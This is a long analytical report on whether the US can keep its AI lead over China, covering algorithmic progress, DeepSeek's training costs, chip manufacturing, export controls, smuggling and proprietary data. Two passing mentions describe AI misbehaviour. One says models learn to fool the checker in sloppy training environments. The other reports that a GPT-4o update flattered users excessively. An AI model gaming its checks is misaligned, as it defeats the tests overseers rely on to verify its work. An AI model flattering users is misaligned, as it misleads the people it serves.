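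Some of the measured progress comes from data. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public recipe and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025 for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they came to only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that many improvements show little benefit in models this small.

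Faster progress in methods shortens a lead if the follower gets the new methods too. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods adding a factor of three, a 7.2-fold handicap means a lag of nine months. If methods instead add a factor of ten, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and the lag falls to ln(7.2) / ln(50) ≈ 0.5 years. Six months is closer than nine to the lags that Epoch AI has measured for recent Chinese models.

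### Methods that need scale

The same improvement in method can help some developers more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that preceded it, which is far short of 22,000. Multiplying the individual gains would still give only 21.7.

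The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes. Each design has some loss (a measure of prediction error) that no amount of compute can remove. The rest falls as a power of training compute *C*:

transformer: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute saving grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold at the compute levels of 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large models, contributed another 3.7. These two changes make up 88 percent of the total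 on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold.

Sharing such a method can increase the leader's advantage. Suppose one developer has ten times as much compute as another. If both use LSTMs, the larger developer's excess loss is 14 percent lower than the smaller one's. If both switch to transformers, both improve, but the difference grows to 19 percent.

The size of these effects is very uncertain. The researchers extrapolated their results to more than 10,000 times the compute used in their largest experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. But the two scale-dependent changes remained the main source of progress in all these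 checks, so the general pattern is more certain than the numbers.

If the pattern holds for newer methods, a developer with few chips may also never discover some of the best ideas, because they will look unremarkable in the small experiments it can run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the pattern is moderate evidence against trying to limit progress in methods without limiting compute.

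### DeepSeek's $5.6 million run

The best-known objection to the importance of compute is based on DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost $5.576 million to train. If a frontier model really cost that little, export controls on chips could not achieve much.

DeepSeek calculated its cost figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or just under two months. Post-training took 5,000 hours, less than 0.2 percent of the total.

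The number of hours is believable because it requires each chip to run at only 17 percent of its peak 8-bit speed (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP divided by the pretraining time is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip). Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concludes that the reported cost is, if anything, high for a model of this design.

But the figure covers only the final run and, as DeepSeek states in the same report, leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* gives a total of 50,000 chips, which includes the weaker H20s. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them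 at $944 million. At DeepSeek's own price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 chips for a year would cost $350 million, or 63 times as much as the final run.

These totals also cover trading, serving customers and work on other models, so calling DeepSeek-V3 a $1.6 billion model would be just as wrong. A rival with the finished recipe could repeat the training for roughly the cost of the run, but the cost of the whole operation is a better guide to what it takes to develop the recipe.

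Even so, DeepSeek did save compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite training for 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek-V3. Most of the difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many. Mixture-of-experts designs had been public for years, so Meta could have used one too, but DeepSeek's engineers still had to make theirs work at this scale with 8-bit arithmetic and slow links between chips.

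DeepSeek followed the usual relation between compute and performance. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an 11-fold saving in compute makes up for more than ten months of a follower's lag. However, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters.

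Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek then used about three times as much compute to pretrain its next flagship, V4-Pro.

### Where a compute advantage fades

DeepSeek-V3 caught up on tests with a maximum score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any such measure the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even if one increases its compute much faster than the other forever, as long as the slower developer's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. For example, a large computer plays better chess than a phone, but both beat the world champion.

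On measures without a maximum, the gap can last. Suppose that an AI agent has a probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. The longest task that it completes with probability *q* has about

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1 percent, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. With 0.5 percent, it can manage 138. The two agents look almost identical on a test of single steps, with 99 and 99.5 percent, yet one can do jobs twice as long.

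It is unclear how much more compute an agent needs to halve its error rate. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a standard scaling law that it needs about 90 times as much, while the MMLU-Pro coefficient implies about eight times.

A compute advantage therefore lasts longer for some purposes than for others. If a state mainly fears that a rival's model will be able to reproduce a known software flaw, withholding chips only delays this. In a contest between attackers and defenders, each side has to beat the other's current models rather than reach a fixed level of capability, so the state with more compute can keep its advantage for as long as it keeps its lead in chips.

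## Whether a lead in chips can be kept

A chip design is a file that a spy can copy. Making millions of working chips from it is much harder, because that takes machines, materials and experience that only a few companies have. In 2026 Nvidia will ship about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, its largest Chinese rival. The US government uses export controls to keep that gap wide.

### From silicon to data centre

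Production begins with *lithography*, in which a machine shines a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and riskier. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan's TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last until 2030, and does not expect Chinese EUV machines before then.

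Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, or *dies*, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially with their area. Epoch's example is a phone chip of 137 mm², of which 70 percent work. For an AI die of 800 mm² with the same density of defects, the share would be

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each. Many reportedly came from TSMC, where Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through a shell company. The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies measure only about 400 mm² each. It can do low-precision arithmetic that the 910C can't, but in H100-equivalents it is a step backwards, at about 0.5 against 0.76.

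The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside it and supply it with data. Nvidia buys HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The US restricted sales to China around the end of 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in volume. Huawei has given one version of the Ascend 950 slower memory, apparently for lack of HBM.

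The controls are much looser on packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one unit. Chinese companies are good at packaging, and they can still import most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year.

Finally, software has to make thousands of chips work together. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

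### The rules in force

Since October 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fit within US limits. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia first sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. After the US government restricted those, Nvidia offered the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. It sold the H20 there until April 2025.

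ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. In 2025 the government agreed to license an exception, the H200, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips. H200s sold to China pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that the exporter must also show that the sale won't reduce the chip capacity available to American customers.

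For months, few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China, which was refusing most deliveries. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible US official, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

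Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, more than a third of Huawei's quarterly output measured in H100-equivalents. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. This was its own decision, so it could resume. Donald Trump also discussed chip exports with Xi Jinping that week, according to *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos* (Diniar, 2026).

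Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Existing data centres with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

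"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many would take about six months to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct frontier training, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites and run its models there. The government will decide on licences case by case, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient.

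### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many. The Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and Nvidia's B300 13.5 quadrillion, so each chip has about a seventh of the speed. Multiplying the two ratios gives

(1.5 / 5.9) × (2 / 13.5) ≈ 0.038

or roughly 25 times less computing power. Converting each company's full mix of chips into H100-equivalents gives nearly the same result, 880,000 against 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

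Huawei may struggle to repeat even this. Only 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. Counting only the chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch puts the gap at about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. It splits the gap into how much more usable memory Nvidia gets and how much more computing power its chips have per gigabyte of memory:

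2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this forecast, China's memory shortage eases quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still makes only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. This is a pessimistic baseline for Huawei because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's production. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips, but it could change its plans.

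Epoch also estimates Huawei's output in 2030 under the optimistic assumption that China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still fewer than Nvidia makes now. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably remain around four years behind until 2030 in both chip speed and total output.

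The gap is smaller for some uses. Serving a model to customers often requires memory bandwidth more than arithmetic. If the best Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. But Nvidia's better software lets buyers use more of the rated speed. The comparison also leaves out other chip designers, such as Google in the United States and Cambricon in China.

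### Horinger from above

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units show roughly how much power a building's computers can use.

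The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have many, enough to cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four show signs of operation, such as water vapour above a tower and coloured "ghosts" where fan blades moved while the satellite was taking the picture.

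Images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. On that assumption, Horinger's three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or between 3 and 12 percent if only the uncertainty about Horinger is counted.

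Colossus 2 therefore has more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. But Horinger is still large enough to train a serious model. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch speculatively estimates for GPT-5 in about 12 days, or in 24 days at half that speed. It is less certain that Chinese developers can get such a run to work on Ascend chips. DeepSeek failed with R2, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

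### How much computing power China has

If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, a lag of four to eight months in their models would be hard to explain. In ChinaTalk's estimate, though, Huawei supplies only about a quarter of the computing power they can use:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Running total, as share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
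| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 7% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 14% |

The last column, calculated from ChinaTalk's figures and a world total of 20 million, helps explain why published estimates of China's share range from 5 percent to an eighth or more. The estimate of about 5 percent comes from the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips owned by Chinese companies. It is close to ChinaTalk's total for legal imports and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives 10 percent, based on customs records and Chinese production since 2022, so it counts chips by where they ended up. Customs records can also include smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of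 exports to China.

ChinaTalk's own figure, "about an eighth", also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented chips are the least certain part of the estimate, but a second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The right share depends on the question. A government that wants to know what China could still use in a crisis should count only the chips in the country, because a foreign data centre can cut off its customers. Rented chips abroad also count when explaining how good Chinese models are today. ChinaTalk doubts that these are much use for large training runs, because communication with distant data centres is delayed. That seems mistaken, since nearly all the communication in a training run takes place inside the data centre. Technopolis News also reports that every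 leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

The expected lag also depends on which share is used. The earlier formula gave nine months for a share of 10 percent. With the same assumptions, it gives about 12 months for 5 percent and seven for 14 percent. Recent Chinese models best fit the seven-month lag.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of the computing power in China, and the upper end more than half.

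Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later locate only about 86,000. Epoch discounted the total because prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators have found only about a quarter of the trade, and got a median of 530,000.

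The second method multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by how much each one sells, and it gave an estimate of 700,000. The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance, because both depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch considers it plausible that investigators detect anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling.

Smuggling has probably undermined the export controls significantly, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But smuggled chips quickly become less important, because the computing capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 60 percent of all capacity ever sold is less than a year old. Smugglers would have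 to keep increasing their shipments just to maintain China's share.

### The argument over tight controls

Supporters of export controls point to how far behind Huawei is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that the gap will reach seventeenfold by 2027. The Council is a think tank and sells neither chips nor models. Anthropic also supports the controls, but it competes with Chinese developers. Some of the best support comes from China, where Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called computing scale the country's most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

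If tight controls ended all smuggling and foreign rental, Chinese developers would lose about half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. By the earlier formula, that would add only about three months to their lag. The effect on growth matters more. If Chinese companies had to rely on domestic chips, and the supply of those grew more slowly than Nvidia's output, the lag would widen every year.

Opponents of the export controls argue that they help China build its own chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up alongside the controls. The company hosts open-weight models, many of them Chinese, so it has an interest in their success. In the year before Epoch published its ownership data, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues that Chinese customers may become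 so used to local chips and software that Nvidia could not win them back even if the controls ended.

This probably applies better to software than to manufacturing. Every Chinese developer that has to use Ascend chips finds faults in CANN that Huawei can fix. But Huawei's output over the next few years depends mainly on memory and chipmaking machines, and extra customers don't provide either. Selling Nvidia chips to China might not weaken Huawei much anyway. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia, which would explain why it turned away most of the H200s.

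The controls also cost American companies sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 to $62 billion next year. The loss may be smaller, because Nvidia has a backlog of orders for its newest chips and says its overall revenue won't suffer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", but Nvidia stands to lose more from the controls than any other company.

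China's electricity supply is a more serious long-run objection. American companies may run short of power for new data centres, while China has plenty. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters EUV by then. For now, China has too few chips to use its extra power. Nvidia also claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, which would let American data centres do more computing with the same power.

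Huawei also links more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and is rated at about 290 H100-equivalents, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. Huawei's next system will join 8,192 chips, but data traveling between distant chips will pass through shared links that may be congested. Linking many chips can help with large mixture-of-experts models, which spread their parts over many chips. It makes better use of Huawei's small supply of chips but doesn't increase that supply.

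### What could end the lead

The US would lose its lead in chips fastest by relaxing its own export controls. If it let Nvidia sell a tenth of its 2026 output to China, Chinese companies would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make this year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. China can also press for sales because it supplies materials that American industry needs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. Meanwhile, Congress is considering bills that would tighten the controls, including one to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

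A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop TSMC's deliveries and therefore most of Nvidia's production. Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, but that figure covers the whole economy. In AI chips, the United States has more to lose, because its lead depends on new chips from TSMC, while Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC. American companies would keep the chips they already have. They hold 72 percent of the world total, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million H100-equivalents, and China holds 10 percent, so they would be ahead by about 12 million. Huawei would need more than a decade to make that many at one million a year, but about a year at the output in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030.

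Huawei hopes for a manufacturing breakthrough from *LogicFolding*, which stacks processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It plans to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030 and aims to match the density of a much more advanced process by 2031. The first results, in a phone chip, include a 54 percent increase in density. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both dies have to work. At the yields in Epoch's example, 49 percent of pairs of phone dies would be good, but less than 2 percent of pairs of 800 mm² dies, before any bonding failures. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack better dies two years before Huawei's stacked Ascend chip. Chinese EUV machines would threaten the lead more, since they would remove the limit on density itself.

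The lead in chips could also last but stop mattering much. Some evidence on scaling suggests that extra computing power improves the largest models less and less. If so, having 25 times as much computing power is a smaller advantage with each generation.

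## Whether proprietary data gives a lasting lead

Unlike chips, which are scarce because very few companies can make them, data is scarce only if its owner keeps it private and nobody else can produce something equally useful. Some specialised data meets that condition, but most of the data behind general-purpose models is public, is for sale, or can be generated with enough chips.

### "The new Saudi Arabia"

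In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that in an age "where data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia". CSET's *Messier than Oil* quotes this line and disputes it. China has 1.4 billion people, and their phones record what they buy, eat and ride. *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (Ryseff, 2020) reports that Chinese experts also expected lax privacy controls to give the country a durable advantage. A 2021 CNAS commentary added that Beijing was restricting access to its own data while taking in data from other countries.

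This view suited the AI of the time. Most commercial systems did one job, such as recommending products, and learned it from records of people's behaviour. Even then, a larger population did not guarantee better data. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), by Matt Sheehan, compared China and the United States on five dimensions. China was ahead on depth, because its apps captured so much of life offline, and on access to footage from public places. The United States was ahead on quality and diversity. The two countries were closer on quantity than on population, because WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world.

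Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, argued in its *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is not "a general-purpose resource". For example, a billion shopping records don't help a model read X-rays.

*The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group ARI, makes a newer version of Lee's claim. It counts at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training in the United States and about five in China, and argues that Chinese developers can read American websites more easily than Americans can read Chinese ones. But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that censors constantly delete Chinese web pages and that data-security law limits what apps like WeChat can share. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

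### What police cameras did for face recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best evidence that a state's data can help its companies. When a Chinese police department hires a company to analyse its camera footage, the company can train an algorithm on that footage and reuse the algorithm in a product for shops. One contract in the study required a system that could handle at least 30 million facial images.

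Beraja and colleagues matched 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with an official register of new software. They could not simply compare companies with and without police contracts, because a contract also brings money, reputation and connections. So they compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per resident with companies whose first came from a prefecture with few. In simplified notation, they estimated

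yᵢₜ = γᵢ + αₜ + βₖ + δₖ × Dataᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *y* is the number of commercial products that company *i* has released by half-year *t*, γ is the company's baseline, and α covers whatever affected the whole industry in that half-year. βₖ is the effect of any police contract after *k* half-years. *Data* is 1 if the contract came from a camera-rich prefecture and 0 otherwise, so δₖ is the additional effect of richer data.

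After three years, companies with camera-rich contracts had gained 1.9 more products than companies with camera-poor contracts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9. That difference is 20 percent of what the companies had released before their contracts. Companies with camera-poor contracts gained about 5.8 products over the same period, so richer data made the gain roughly a third larger. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues left out Beijing and Shanghai or controlled for contract size.

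The study counts products but does not measure their accuracy, and it infers access to data from the number of cameras. Because it compares Chinese companies with each other, it can't show how far the data put China ahead of other countries.

Face recognition is an unusually favourable case because police footage contains exactly what the product needs, and no private company could film the same streets. A general-purpose model that writes software or answers legal questions would learn very little from this footage. Beraja and colleagues suggest the effect might also appear with health records and satellite data, which are specialised too.

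### Public text and when it runs out

General-purpose models learn most of their broad knowledge from public text, which developers in both countries can collect. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, according to Luong, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Patel and Han's experiments showed that selecting this text better can matter a great deal, but their gains came from public datasets that a rival could also use.

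Luong cites an estimate by Epoch AI that leading developers will exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A simple calculation gives a similar date. Under the usual scaling rules, the best amount of text grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, text grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Starting from Qwen3-Max in September 2025, the text would last

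ln(300 / 36) / ln(√5) ≈ 2.6 years

or until spring 2028. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens it would run out around the end of 2026, and with 1,000 trillion in late 2029. A tenfold difference in the stock changes the date by less than three years.

Both countries use largely the same public text, so running out of it would not by itself favour either one. A developer with a good private substitute would gain an advantage.

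### Archives, experts and practice tasks

Private archives are one possible substitute. Luong lists search results, social media feeds, scientific publications and digitised microfilm among the sources that American developers use. Much of this material is for sale. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, but Reddit has also sold a licence to OpenAI. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, which a Chinese developer could also buy.

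In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that American courts can't easily reach could use those libraries without paying, so copyright may cost the leader more than the follower.

A few archives are exclusive. Google owns YouTube, for example, and no rival can legally copy all of it. This should help Google with video, but it has not been decisive for general ability. When Kimi K3 was released, the two models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which own no comparable platform.

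Developers also pay lawyers, chemists and programmers to write difficult tasks, model answers and marking schemes. These show an AI model how a professional works, which ordinary web pages rarely do. Surge AI, which supplies this kind of data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and in June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Surge's competitor Scale AI. Google and OpenAI then pulled back from Scale, reportedly because a supplier partly owned by Meta could learn what they were working on.

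A rival can't see a developer's private tasks, but it can hire experts to write similar ones. China has plenty of suitable people. ARI gives a projection of 77,000 new Chinese doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 American. The head start from expert-written tasks therefore lasts about as long as it takes a competitor to notice which tasks it lacks and pay experts to write them.

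The same is true of *reinforcement-learning environments*, simulated workplaces where a model practises a job and software checks the result. An environment might be a copy of an online shop with an order to correct, or a program with a hidden bug. Environments have become important because so much recent progress has come from post-training. But DeepSeek used software to generate more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for V3.2, its December 2025 model. Building good environments still takes skill, because a model learns to fool the checker in a sloppy one, but that skill is closer to a method than to a stock of data.

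### Making data with chips

The simplest kind of synthetic data is text that a model has rewritten. While developing Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot trained a model on the same encyclopedia text repeated ten times, and the model answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. When the training used ten different rewritings once each, the score rose to 28.9 percent. Rewriting helps a model learn more from scarce text, but it adds no new facts.

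Synthetic data can go further where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, and the developer keeps the attempts that work. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, each correct solution costs 20 attempts on average. A developer with ten times as many chips can therefore make ten times as much of this data. (Distilling a rival's model is cheaper.)

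As a result, the date when public text runs out matters less than it seemed to a few years ago, at least for skills that software can check. Legal judgement, taste in writing and most practical advice still depend on people. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself, and Sheehan's 2019 analysis for MacroPolo anticipated the main consequence of such methods, which is that they could make data less valuable and advanced chips and research talent more so. If a developer can turn computing power into data, an advantage in data partly reflects an advantage in chips.

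### The data flywheel

Records of how customers use a model are harder for a rival to obtain than books or practice tasks. They could also create a *data flywheel*, in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop were strong enough, the company with the most users would keep extending its lead.

The loop works well when users repeat one action many times and immediately show whether the software got it right. The programming tool Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Its model handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. After Cursor trained it on these reactions, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28 percent.

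Conversations are less informative, because users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Training on their approval can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and it partly blamed extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each additional user also helps less as the total grows. Suppose a company asks *n* users which of two versions of a model they prefer. The margin of error is about 1/√*n*, so 2,500 votes are enough to detect a preference of 52 to 48, while detecting 50.1 to 49.9 takes a million. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, which is plenty for either test. A much larger audience mainly helps a company find rare failures. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations turns up ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations, but only once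 every ten days in a service with one million.

ByteDance has the most users and revenue of the six leading Chinese companies, but the best recent Chinese models on Epoch's index came from Alibaba and Moonshot. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic can't use all their records for training, because they promise not to train on business customers' data by default.

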